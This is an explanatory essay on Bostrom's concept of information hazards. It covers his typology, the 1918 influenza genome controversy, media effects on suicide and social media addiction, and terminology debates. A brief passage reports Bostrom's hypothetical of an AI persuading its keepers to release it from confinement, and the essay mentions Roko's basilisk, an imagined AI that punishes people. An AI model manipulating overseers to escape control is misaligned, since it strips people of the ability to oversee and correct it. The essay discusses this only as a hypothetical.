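# Information hazards: what the concept means, and whether ideas or media could weaken a society

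## What is an information hazard?

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in a 2011 paper. The term covers cases as different as the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb and the ending of a film.

A well-documented case dates from October 2005. American researchers had sequenced the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed between 20 and 50 million people, and used it to rebuild the virus in a laboratory. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, *Nature* published the sequence on 6 October, and *Science* published a paper the next day on the rebuilt virus's effects in mice. The full genome went into GenBank, a public online database.

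Fauci and Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, defended the decision on behalf of the two federal agencies they headed, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They expected the sequence to help researchers monitor H5N1, the bird flu then spreading in Asia. H5N1 already had five of the ten genetic changes that they linked to human-to-human spread in 1918. They wrote that the benefits of such research "far outweigh any theoretical risks". A federal advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed both papers and unanimously endorsed publication. But American Scientist reports that last-minute concerns from federal agencies nearly stopped the papers.

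Within two weeks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times*. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They argued that a bomb-maker who has the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas building a virus takes no rare material. A bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, they wrote, and a contagious virus tens of millions. They suggested that journals could print particular findings, such as which mutation made the virus so virulent, and that scientists who gave security assurances could see the exact genome. They also admitted that it was too late to withdraw this genome.

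CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* responds to the worry about bioterrorism by explaining that the technique for rebuilding the virus was already common in laboratories, two antiviral drugs worked against similar viruses, and part of the population probably had some immunity left. CDC also placed the rebuilt virus under the legal controls that cover dangerous pathogens, and later destroyed its stock. Terrence Tumpey, who had led the reconstruction, explained in *100 years after the great pandemic* that the agency did not want the virus "sitting in the freezer" and could, with approval, make it again. He told Relias Media, in *One century after the great pandemic of 1918*, that laboratories can now make influenza vaccines from a sequence alone. The virus's sequence therefore remains useful to both vaccine makers and attackers, even though CDC destroyed its stock.

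The argument came back in February 2026, this time over what AI models can learn from such data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed sorting biological data into five tiers, with no restrictions on the lowest, which holds the vast majority of the data. Part of their evidence comes from Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of the paper's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This is early evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe their tiers as hypotheses that still need testing. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers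 had endorsed controls of this kind, and noted that such data cannot be taken back once it is on the open web. The proposal is close to what Kurzweil and Joy wanted in 2005, except that it applies only to newly created data, not to data that is already public.

### The definition, part by part

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm ...".

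Bostrom's definition covers only true information. The 1918 sequence was dangerous because it was accurate, since nobody could build a working virus from a badly garbled one. Bostrom sets aside the harm that false information does because many of its forms are obvious. For example, a patient who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe will take it. He also sets aside philosophical doubts about truth and assumes that there are truths and that people sometimes know them. A false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail therefore lies outside the definition, however much damage it does, while an accurate report that the bank's share price has dropped could fall inside it.

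"Potential dissemination" means that the risk begins before anyone publishes. In the summer of 2005, parts of the sequence were still in the researchers' own files, but they were already a hazard because someone might leak, steal or print them. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to military research. A country that designs a new weapon also creates plans that spies can copy, and may end up fighting against its own inventions. Telling even one person counts as dissemination.

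Information can cause harm in two ways. It can hurt the person who receives it. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news on days when he planned to watch a football match later, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, always dropped hints about the result. Information can also help someone hurt others, as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The 1918 genome is a hazard of this second kind, since reading it injures nobody. "Agent" here means anyone or anything able to act, such as a burglar or a hostile state.

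Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose point of view one takes. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, they can use the information to harm the criminal. Bostrom does not count this as a risk if the arrest is right, but he adds that it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

An information hazard is a risk, so it may never cause harm. A writer for Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous but later proves safe. The paper was still an information hazard when it appeared, because there was a specific reason to expect harm. When someone has no such reason but suspects there might be one, the writer prefers the phrase "potential information hazard", and advises against applying the label to all of biology. This advice is sensible because almost any fact could hurt somebody, and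 a term that applied to every fact wouldn't help an editor decide what to print.

Under this definition, the harm can be small, as in the football match, and the information can do more good than harm. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that societies may invest too little in gathering and spreading knowledge even after counting all the risks. Fauci and Gerberding could therefore have accepted that the 1918 genome was an information hazard and published it anyway. They disagreed with Kurzweil and Joy about how likely an attack was, how bad it would be and how much the research would help, and calling the genome an information hazard does not resolve those questions.

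Besides false information, Bostrom excludes commands, which he considers a trivial case. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" passes on information that can lead to great harm, but the harm comes from the utterance's role as an order, which philosophers call its performative function.

He catalogues the ways true information can do harm, sorting them by how the information travels and what it damages. He says that he does not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, though readers sometimes forget this. The paper is good evidence that a given kind of harm is conceivable, and often that it has happened at least once.

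### Where the idea came from

The idea that knowledge can be dangerous is much older than the term "information hazard". Bostrom notes that forbidden knowledge is a common theme in literature and in many mythologies, and he mentions related stories, such as the myth of Medusa, in which merely seeing something is harmful.

Modern societies also withhold a good deal of information with little controversy. Courts shield jurors from material that might prejudice them, clinics protect patients' identities, and firms guard their trade secrets. Patients in a drug trial do not learn who received the placebo, because knowing would spoil the result. Bostrom treats these as accepted exceptions to a general rule in favour of knowledge, which is so widely shared that even its apparent opponents follow it. For example, a creationist who wants evolution out of the classroom thinks the theory is false, rather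 than a truth that should be hidden.

Arguments for holding back whole fields of research had appeared before Bostrom's paper. He cites a 2000 essay by Joy, who later co-wrote the complaint about the 1918 genome, which urged scientists to give up certain lines of work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Bostrom supplied a general vocabulary. *Information Hazards* already contained the definition and the same two exclusions in a draft (Bostrom, 2009), which opened with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". The final version appeared two years later in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*. By then the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza were all public, and Bostrom lists them among his reasons for concern about machines that make DNA to order.

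### What it would mean to weaken a society

Somebody who obtains a virus genome could cause harm in two steps, by building the virus and releasing it. Bostrom also mentions a much less direct possibility: perhaps one could argue that television has an effect on people in the aggregate not very different from that of widespread recreational use of opiates. The damage would build up from many mild exposures across millions of viewers, not from any single programme, and there might be no attacker.

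He offers this as speculation and gives no evidence for it, but it raises the larger question of whether ideas or widely used media could leave a whole society less able to think and act. His definition does not fully cover this question, because media carry falsehood and entertainment as well as truth. Answering it requires some account of what a weakened society would look like.

Collective reasoning is a population's capacity to form accurate shared beliefs, notice and correct its errors, and reach decisions it can act on. In this section, a weaker society is one in which that capacity has fallen. Researchers on crisis policy use a closely related term, epistemic security. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, define it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses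 reliable information. They value it because timely decisions and joint action depend on it. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, defines it more briefly as a society's collective ability "to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information".

*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a British example from 2019, when false rumours spread on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was in trouble. The rumours were believable because the bank's share price really had fallen. Customers withdrew their money from a solvent bank, and its reassurances did not persuade all of them. Each customer was trying to be careful, but together their withdrawals could have hurt everyone with an account.

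Researchers can measure each of those failures. They can test the accuracy of beliefs by asking questions with known answers and comparing, for example, the scores of people who saw a broadcast with those of people who did not. Surveys measure trust; Seger cites a figure of 43% for the share of Britons who believe their government is trustworthy. The ability to agree and act is harder to measure, but researchers can look for indirect evidence, such as whether the losing side accepts an election result or whether residents leave when officials order an evacuation.

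Any of these measures can mislead when read alone. Trust should fall when a government starts to lie, for example, and people can agree on something false and act on it together energetically. The clearest sign of a weakened society would be that people's beliefs became less accurate while they also lost trust in sources that still deserve it, or lost the ability to settle disputes that evidence could settle.

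Much of the writing on this subject relies on imagined crises. In September 2025 Demos, a British think tank, and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts to create four of them. In one, hostile states spread exaggerated reports about British banks over a long period, small but real thefts from accounts then come to light, and a national bank run follows. Exercises like this help planners find weak points, but they do not show how probable such a collapse is. Seger says it has not happened because the right factors have not yet aligned, but that explanation would fit any period of calm, however long.

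The rest has to be measured, and readers need a few terms to follow the measurements. A feed algorithm is software that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. A later difference beyond what chance would produce is then due to the treatment. An effect size is the size of that difference, often given in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the average.

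Suppose a survey scores trust from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be a shift of two points, which hardly anyone would notice in a friend. Across a whole country, that shift might matter a good deal if it lasted, but very little if it faded within a week. An experiment on individuals can also miss what happens when everyone changes at once. If researchers pay someone to leave a social network for a month, that person still lives among people who use it, hears their news and votes in the same elections.

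## How does Bostrom classify the ways true information can do harm?

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information reaches people, for example as raw data, a general idea or a vivid story. He also sorts them by the harm that follows, such as an enemy growing stronger or a market breaking down.

Bostrom classifies each hazard both by how the information is transferred and by the harm it does. If a spy steals a weapon's blueprint, the information is transferred as data and strengthens an enemy. Merely hearing that the weapon works also strengthens the enemy, but in that case the information is transferred as an idea. The difference affects what a government can do, since it can lock up a blueprint but can hardly hide a test explosion.

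### Six ways for information to travel

A data hazard comes from specific, detailed data, such as the 1918 influenza genome. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which applies Bostrom's definition to biosecurity, argues that biological information is becoming a greater security concern than biological materials.

An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without detailed information. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission to work out the rest. Even a demonstration that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it.

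An attention hazard can come from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and drawing attention to an effective one saves them the work of finding it. In Bostrom's example, a country's security debate concentrates on viral attacks, and its adversaries may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom found *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, "rather dull", but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

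In a template hazard, people copy an example, often without noticing. A company may imitate how a competitor organises its work, and a child may pick up the habits of delinquent friends.

A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Some research topics attract crackpots, so a serious scientist who works on one may unfairly lose standing. Society also loses if the most capable researchers avoid the topic, or if they use needlessly technical methods because crackpots find those hard to mimic.

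An evocation hazard depends on how information is presented. A vivid description of an event can set off psychological reactions that a dry account would not.

Bostrom thinks attention, template, signalling and evocation hazards are especially easy to overlook. They also matter most for broadcasters and social networks, which can create all four without revealing anything new.

### Six kinds of harm

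Bostrom's second scheme has six families. His table names 27 hazards in all, some of them subtypes of others.

| Family | Source of the harm | Hazards in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Information strengthens a rival, or puts its holder at a disadvantage or in danger | Competitiveness, enemy, intellectual property, commitment, knowing too much |
| Social organisation and markets | Information upsets expectations on which people's dealings with each other depend | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition |
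| Irrationality and error | Information combines with false beliefs, biases or weak self-control | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying |
| Valuable states and activities | Information spoils a pleasure, a mood or a state of mind worth having | Psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value, embarrassment |
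| Information technology systems | Computers and networks malfunction, or serve harmful ends | Information system, infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence |
| Development | Growing knowledge gives people dangerous capabilities | Development |

Many of these hazards threaten one person or one firm. For example, a job applicant can lose to a rival who knew more. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver can win because the opponent knows that this driver cannot swerve in time. Taking off the blindfold would be a commitment hazard, since seeing the road would make the driver's threat not to swerve less credible.

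Adversarial risks can also affect a whole country. The United States relies unusually heavily on electronics, so Bostrom suggests that it might be wise not to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, in case the designs leak. He includes the Khmer Rouge's attempt to exterminate Cambodia's entire intellectual class in his category of knowing too much, though he adds that dangerous knowledge was at most one of several causes. Most of the hazards that could weaken collective reasoning, however, don't require an enemy.

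### Norms, markets and useful ignorance

A norm hazard arises when information disrupts the expectations that sustain a social norm. In a society with little corruption, people may do best by being honest, but in a very corrupt one honest people lose out. A true report that corruption is common could therefore make readers less honest. It could also lead to prosecutions, so an editor who recognises the norm hazard still has to decide whether to print the report. Bostrom also counts money as a norm, since people accept it expecting that others will too. He includes information cascades as well, in which people copy those before them and disregard their own evidence.

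An information asymmetry hazard arises when one side of a deal knows more than the other. The seller of a used car usually knows whether it is any good. Buyers suspect that it isn't and offer a low price, so owners of good cars don't sell, and mostly bad cars remain on the market. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to health insurance. If customers can learn their genetic risks but insurers can't legally see the results, people at high risk buy more insurance and premiums rise. People at low risk then drop out, and premiums rise again. But he calls a complete collapse unrealistic, because much of the variation in health comes from chance and other non-genetic causes.

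Information can also harm insurance when both the insurer and the customer learn it. Insurance makes the fortunate pay for the unfortunate, and selfish people agree to this only while they do not know which group they will be in. Bostrom calls information that removes this shared ignorance an unveiling hazard. The name refers to the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who described a just society as one that people would choose without knowing their own place in it. In politics, rich people might stop supporting welfare if they were certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it. Support for free speech might weaken if most people were sure that no censor would ever silence them.

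Bostrom also finds an unveiling hazard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each of many rounds whether to cooperate or cheat. While neither knows which round will be the last, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other may punish cheating later. Once they know the number of rounds, both have a reason to cheat in the last one. Both can foresee this, so they also gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

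In a recognition hazard, a fact that everyone knows privately does harm by becoming common knowledge, meaning that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People may learn nothing new about the matter itself. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. The other pretends not to notice. The first then remarks that the room is rather hot, which gives his companion an excuse to open the window. They avoid embarrassment as long as neither says aloud what both know.

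These examples come mostly from economics and game theory. They explain clearly how a true fact could do damage, but they depend on assumptions about what people want and expect. The prisoner's dilemma argument, for instance, works only if both players reason back from the last round to the first and trust each other to do so.

### Bad ideas, distraction and buried facts

An ideological hazard arises when information combines with a person's false or incomplete beliefs and leads them in a bad direction. Bostrom imagines a man named Bob who believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true and that he must obey it. Bob has not yet read the line that tells him to drink sea water. If someone tells him about it, he learns a true fact about the book and is harmed by acting on it.

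Bostrom thinks twentieth-century history amply shows how dangerous bad ideologies can be. But he points out that the American civil rights movement also had an ideology, and that in a society with slavery the right programme would be radical. He knows of no simple and generally acceptable way to tell good ideologies from bad. Where the danger comes from partial knowledge, he suggests giving people more information. Bob, for example, might be safe if he knew more about sea water or about who wrote the scripture.

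A biasing hazard arises when true information triggers or strengthens an existing bias. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give higher estimates, even though the wheel was obviously irrelevant. Learning about biases can also make people's reasoning worse, because it gives them clever arguments for dismissing objections. Bostrom also lists the reverse, a de-biasing hazard. Inventors and entrepreneurs who overestimate their chances of success may benefit everyone else, and an accurate view of the odds would discourage some of them.

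Irrelevant information can hide relevant information, which Bostrom calls an information-burying hazard. Lawyers who must hand over incriminating documents sometimes bury them among so many other papers that the prosecution cannot find them before the trial. Every page may be accurate and harmless by itself. A public that receives far more news than it can read faces a similar problem, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

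Distraction and temptation hazards depend on limited self-control. For example, an advertising jingle distracts someone who wants to think about something else, or a vivid account of a fine wine tempts a recovering alcoholic. Bostrom's comparison of television with opiates belongs to this category. He grants that distraction perhaps does only minor damage in most individual cases, but thinks future media, such as immersive virtual reality, might prove enormously addictive.

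Bostrom's comparison of television to opiates is hard to test because he does not specify which effects they might share. Opiates relieve pain, cause dependence and can make users drowsy. Viewers who keep watching when they would rather stop have trouble with self-control, but that need not make them worse at judging a politician's claims. Bostrom's own explanation is that information can have drug-like effects when it is presented to the senses in certain ways. On that reading, even meaningless content could have the same effect.

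Bostrom's neuropsychological hazards depend on how human brains happen to work. In discussing them, he mentions a Japanese cartoon broadcast in 1997 that showed an explosion with flashing lights. Ambulances took 685 children to hospital. Between 5 and 10% of viewers had mild symptoms, though mass hysteria may have caused some of these cases. The effect was sudden and there were no reports of lasting damage, so the episode is poor evidence for a slow decline in how people think.

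A mindset hazard is the risk that information will change someone's basic attitude for the worse, which could also affect a society's judgement. Bostrom suggests that too much knowledge of the dark side of human affairs may make people cynical. He cites Friedrich Nietzsche's warning that an excess of history can weaken people's zest for life and stifle new art, but takes no position on whether Nietzsche was right.

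Bostrom has firmer evidence about embarrassment. Meade and Stasavage studied what happened when the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. Members became less willing to voice dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. The transcripts were accurate, and the public had good reasons to want them, but they appear to have made the group worse at reasoning together. The study covers only one committee of experts, who may worry about their reputations more than most people do.

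### Harmful systems and dangerous progress

Bostrom puts the risks from computers and networks in a separate family. An infrastructure failure hazard is the risk that an information system will break down, as when corrupted data spreads through the software that banks rely on. An infrastructure misuse hazard is the risk that a system will work as designed but serve a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a government database about citizens, which a later government may use to find and punish opponents even if the one that built it was trustworthy. He has the same worry about companies such as Google, and asks readers to imagine a modern Stalin searching through emails that people wrote before he came to power.

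Development hazards come from progress in a whole field. Physicists who studied atoms out of curiosity laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom also counts medical advances that save infants as a development hazard because they may contribute to overpopulation, but he notes that this does not make the advances bad overall.

One of Bostrom's examples concerns a society's ability to correct its mistakes. He suggests that surveillance, lie detection and drugs that alter behaviour might all improve, and that social scientists might learn to predict what sets off an uprising. At worst, he thinks, such knowledge could make new and permanent forms of totalitarianism possible. He does not estimate how likely this is.

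### Classifying copycat suicides

Bostrom classifies the "Werther effect", a rise in suicides after media reports of a suicide, as a role model hazard, one of the hazards he groups under irrationality and error. Researchers named the effect after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. A number of young men in Europe reportedly did the same after it was published.

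Later evidence is considerably stronger than what Bostrom had in 2011. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) based its main analysis on 20 studies that compared deaths before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks (typically about four) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

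Nobody could ethically run a randomised experiment on this question, so other events may explain part of the rise. Results also varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The size of the effect in single cases is equally uncertain. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* estimated that the United States had about 1,841 more suicides over four months than forecast from earlier trends, but could not establish with certainty that his death caused the increase.

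A single news report can carry several of the hazards that Bostrom classifies by how information is transferred. In a report of a celebrity's suicide, the death offers a template, details of the method are a data hazard, front-page placement is an attention hazard, and dramatic language is an evocation hazard. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) addresses each of these, advising journalists to take particular care with celebrities, leave out the method, keep the story away from the top of the news, not repeat it unduly, and avoid sensational wording. It also encourages stories about people who came through a crisis, since some studies link them to small reductions in suicidal thoughts, which suggests that a template can protect people as well as harm them.

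This advice matches Bostrom's modes, which suggests that his scheme is useful. An editor can use it to remove particular hazards from a story and still report the death. But it is unclear from the evidence how much each mode contributes. Celebrity deaths usually get more prominent and more emotional coverage than other suicides, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of template, attention and evocation. The 30% figure is the best clue that details matter, although some of those people might otherwise have used a different method.

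It is also uncertain how many lives the advice saves. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries and regions. News reports were about a third more likely to leave out the suicide method after guidelines were released. Only three of the studies counted deaths, too few for a firm conclusion.

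### Where social media platforms fit

A social media platform is a channel for information. Much of what it carries is neither secret nor dangerous, though individual posts can be hazards of almost any kind. The platform as a whole fits best under Bostrom's categories of infrastructure misuse, distraction and development hazards.

A feed algorithm that holds users' attention for longer than they would like does not clearly fit Bostrom's category of infrastructure misuse. He introduces the category with systems that cause harm by working as intended, which could describe such an algorithm, but his formal definition is narrower and requires the system to serve "some harmful purpose". A foreign government that spreads propaganda through a platform meets that condition, but a company that wants to sell advertising does not obviously do so, even if its users end up worse off.

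The distraction category fits such a company better, and regulators have started to make a similar argument. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, none of which depends on what the videos are about. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), the Commission reasoned that the app "rewards" users with new content, which increases the urge to keep scrolling, and cited research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

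In May 2026 TikTok could still contest the finding (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it may fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission wants design changes such as screen-time breaks and gradually switching off infinite scroll.

A Los Angeles jury reached a related conclusion about Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook. It found that the company had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta appealed in July 2026, and so did YouTube, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict and the Commission's finding concern harm to users, and neither shows that a population has become worse at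 forming accurate beliefs or making decisions, which would take a different kind of evidence.

Development is a third possible category, because platforms grew out of progress in computing and in research on what keeps people engaged. The label fits but is too broad to be very informative, since it applies equally to nuclear physics and infant medicine.

### Where language models fit

A language model can also give people dangerous facts. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) applies Bostrom's definition to models that can retrieve and explain such knowledge and help a user apply it, and predicts that the hazard will grow as models become more capable. Much of this knowledge may already be public. If so, the model poses something close to an attention hazard, because it does the searching that would otherwise slow an attacker down.

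AI researchers often use the term "information hazard" more narrowly than Bostrom does. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) quotes his full definition, but the risks it covers under that heading are leaks and correct guesses about private or sensitive matters. For example, a model might reveal a trade secret from its training data or infer a person's state of health. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes the same narrow category in a list of AI risks, separate from misinformation. In such lists the term mostly concerns privacy and security and leaves out Bostrom's ideological, distraction and norm hazards.

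A language model is also only partly a channel because, unlike a telephone network, it composes new text, some of it false. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) describes AI systems that add information to a society and then learn from the mixture they helped to create. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that errors could build up this way as AI agents produce more of what other AI systems read. Bostrom's scheme covers only the true part of a model's output, even though users may be unable to tell it from the false part.

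Bostrom defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it controls. He had in mind a system far more advanced than a language model, although the category might seem to fit one. His example is a system that could persuade its human keepers to let it out of confinement. He also classifies the category inconsistently. His table lists it under information technology systems, but in the text he excludes AI from information system hazards except in special cases, such as a computer virus that infects an AI, and assigns the remaining AI risks to the development family. The table omits robot hazard, which he defines alongside artificial intelligence hazard.

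### Overlaps and missing rankings

Other categories overlap too. A role model hazard is by nature a template hazard, so classification by how information travels is not fully independent of classification by effect. Bostrom labels embarrassment "mixed" because it combines psychological distress, lost reputation and competitive disadvantage. He admits that the line between development hazards and adversarial risks is somewhat vague. His table makes enemy hazard a subtype of competitiveness hazard, but his text puts them at the same level. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same case differently, which would be a serious problem for anyone counting hazards of each kind but matters less to an editor who only wants a list of things to check.

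Bostrom's typology has no single category for damage to collective reasoning, which is a larger drawback when asking whether media can weaken a society. The relevant hazards are spread over several families: one includes norms and recognition; another includes ideology, bias and buried facts; and a third includes cynicism and embarrassment. A platform might contribute a little to each hazard, and the typology provides no way to add up the effects.

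Bostrom does not classify hazards by severity, so his examples include both a spoiled football match and a nuclear war. He notes that development hazards alone range from trivial to existential, where an existential hazard is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some later researchers have tried to set priorities, at least for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts and used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their judgements in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Its list of risks includes overreliance on AI and a "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world. Such a ranking is based on what experts expect, so it can guide research but cannot replace measurements of the harm itself.

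## Is the concept well defined, and whom does it serve?

Personalised misinformation, which is on the experts' list of AI risks, could do great damage, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it is false. Critics disagree about whom the information has to harm. They also object that almost any fact could qualify, and suspect that the label mostly helps people who want to keep secrets.

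### Does the information have to be true?

Much propaganda is false, and some is neither true nor false. A slogan such as "our nation deserves an empire" expresses a value, and a novel can glorify war without claiming that its events happened. Bostrom's definition covers true information, so it leaves out most of this propaganda, although anyone worried about a society's ability to reason would want to include it.

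One of Bostrom's own examples also suggests that the word "true" in his definition excludes very little. He counts the scripture that tells Bob to drink sea water as an information hazard because Bob learns something true, namely what the scripture says. But a man who hears a false report on a trusted radio station that his bank has failed also learns something true, namely what the station reported. If Bob's case counts, it is hard to see why this one doesn't.

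Treating truth and falsehood separately is still useful in practice, because people can answer a false claim by correcting it, whereas correcting errors in a virus genome would only make it more useful to an attacker. But corrections often work poorly. Convergence Analysis points out in *Memetic downside risks* (2020) that retracted information often keeps influencing people's reasoning, even when they remember the retraction well.

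In *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) classify harmful content by truth and intent. They define misinformation as false content shared without intent to harm, disinformation as false content shared to cause harm, and malinformation as genuine information shared to cause harm. They use these terms instead of "fake news", which they consider inadequate for such a complex problem.

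Malinformation is the closest of the three to an information hazard, but it depends on motive. The scientists who published the 1918 influenza genome wanted to help other researchers, so the genome was an information hazard but not malinformation. If a rival posted a politician's genuine medical records online to humiliate her, the records would be both. Read literally, the definition of malinformation also covers authentic documents that a reporter publishes to bring down a corrupt minister. Bostrom can exclude such documents because he does not count rightful harm as a risk.

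Convergence Analysis drops the requirement of truth in its concept of memetic downside risks, which are risks of unintended harm from the way ideas change as they spread. (A "meme" is an idea that passes from person to person.) These ideas can be true or false claims, moral principles or plans. For example, claims about alternative medicine may spread because they are simpler and more impressive than what doctors say, and patients may then put off better treatment. This is a memetic risk but not an information hazard, because the claims are false. A virus genome in the hands of a would-be murderer is dangerous even if nobody passes it on or garbles it, so it is an information hazard without being a memetic risk.

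Even this broader concept covers only unintended harm, so it excludes the damage that a government means to do with its propaganda. "Disinformation" covers the false claims in that propaganda but not its value judgements. None of these terms covers everything that people fear from the media, so anyone who claims that media weaken a society has to specify what kind of content does the damage and how.

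People must also often decide whether to share an idea before they know whether it is true. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (2023) discusses untested ideas for building dangerous technologies. Sharing such an idea is dangerous if it works and spreads an error if it doesn't. Both are reasons to keep quiet, but onlookers may wrongly conclude that someone who keeps quiet believes the idea. The post recommends calling such an idea "infohazardous if true".

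Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Some onlookers took the caution around this idea as a sign that the threat was real, while others decided that the cautious people were fools.

A reader objected that false ideas can be dangerous too, because belief in a Northwest Passage drew many European expeditions into the Arctic. Another reader replied that the failed expeditions improved the maps. Both points support judging an untested idea by what people are likely to do with it as well as by whether it is true.

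### Who has to come to harm?

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers both a spoiler, which hurts the person who hears it, and the smallpox genome, which doesn't hurt the person who reads it but could help them kill a great many others. Two proposals would separate these kinds of hazard.

The word "cognitohazard", which comes from the collaborative fiction website SCP Foundation, was proposed in this debate in 2020 to mean information that harms the person who knows it. A mild example is a tune that someone cannot get out of their head. A grave one is an easy method of suicide, if the person who learns it is suicidal. Some information harms only certain people. The news that an online shop sells sweets in five-pound bags, for example, is a danger only to people who cannot resist them. The proposal keeps the broad meaning of "information hazard" and treats cognitohazards as one kind.

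Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, wanted to narrow the term instead. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he reserved "infohazard" for information that people would rather not hear themselves, such as the ending of a novel they are still reading. He chose "exfohazard" for information that helps the average person who has it but harms society if many people have it. His example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Anyone who knew the method could profit by selling it, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did.

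Yudkowsky thought that "infohazard" had acquired "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information that harms whoever hears it, and he did not want those connotations to affect discussions of ordinary dangerous secrets. Such harmful information is common in fiction, as in David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT*, where an image kills people who look at it.

The reader who had proposed "cognitohazard" replied to Yudkowsky that people in biodefence already used the word in Bostrom's sense and should be allowed to keep it. In that reader's experience the narrow meaning was quite uncommon, though usage in AI might differ. This is only one person's impression, but it fits how biosecurity researchers write about the 1918 genome. Some people did adopt "exfohazard". It appears in the titles of three posts in the information hazards index on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Yudkowsky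 posted his proposal, the latest from February 2025.

Three cases show where the terms differ.

| Case | Information hazard (Bostrom) | Cognitohazard, or "infohazard" in Yudkowsky's sense | Exfohazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending of a novel, told to someone still reading it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The smallpox genome | Yes | No | Yes |
| A murderer's phone location records, in police hands | Only from the murderer's point of view | No | No |

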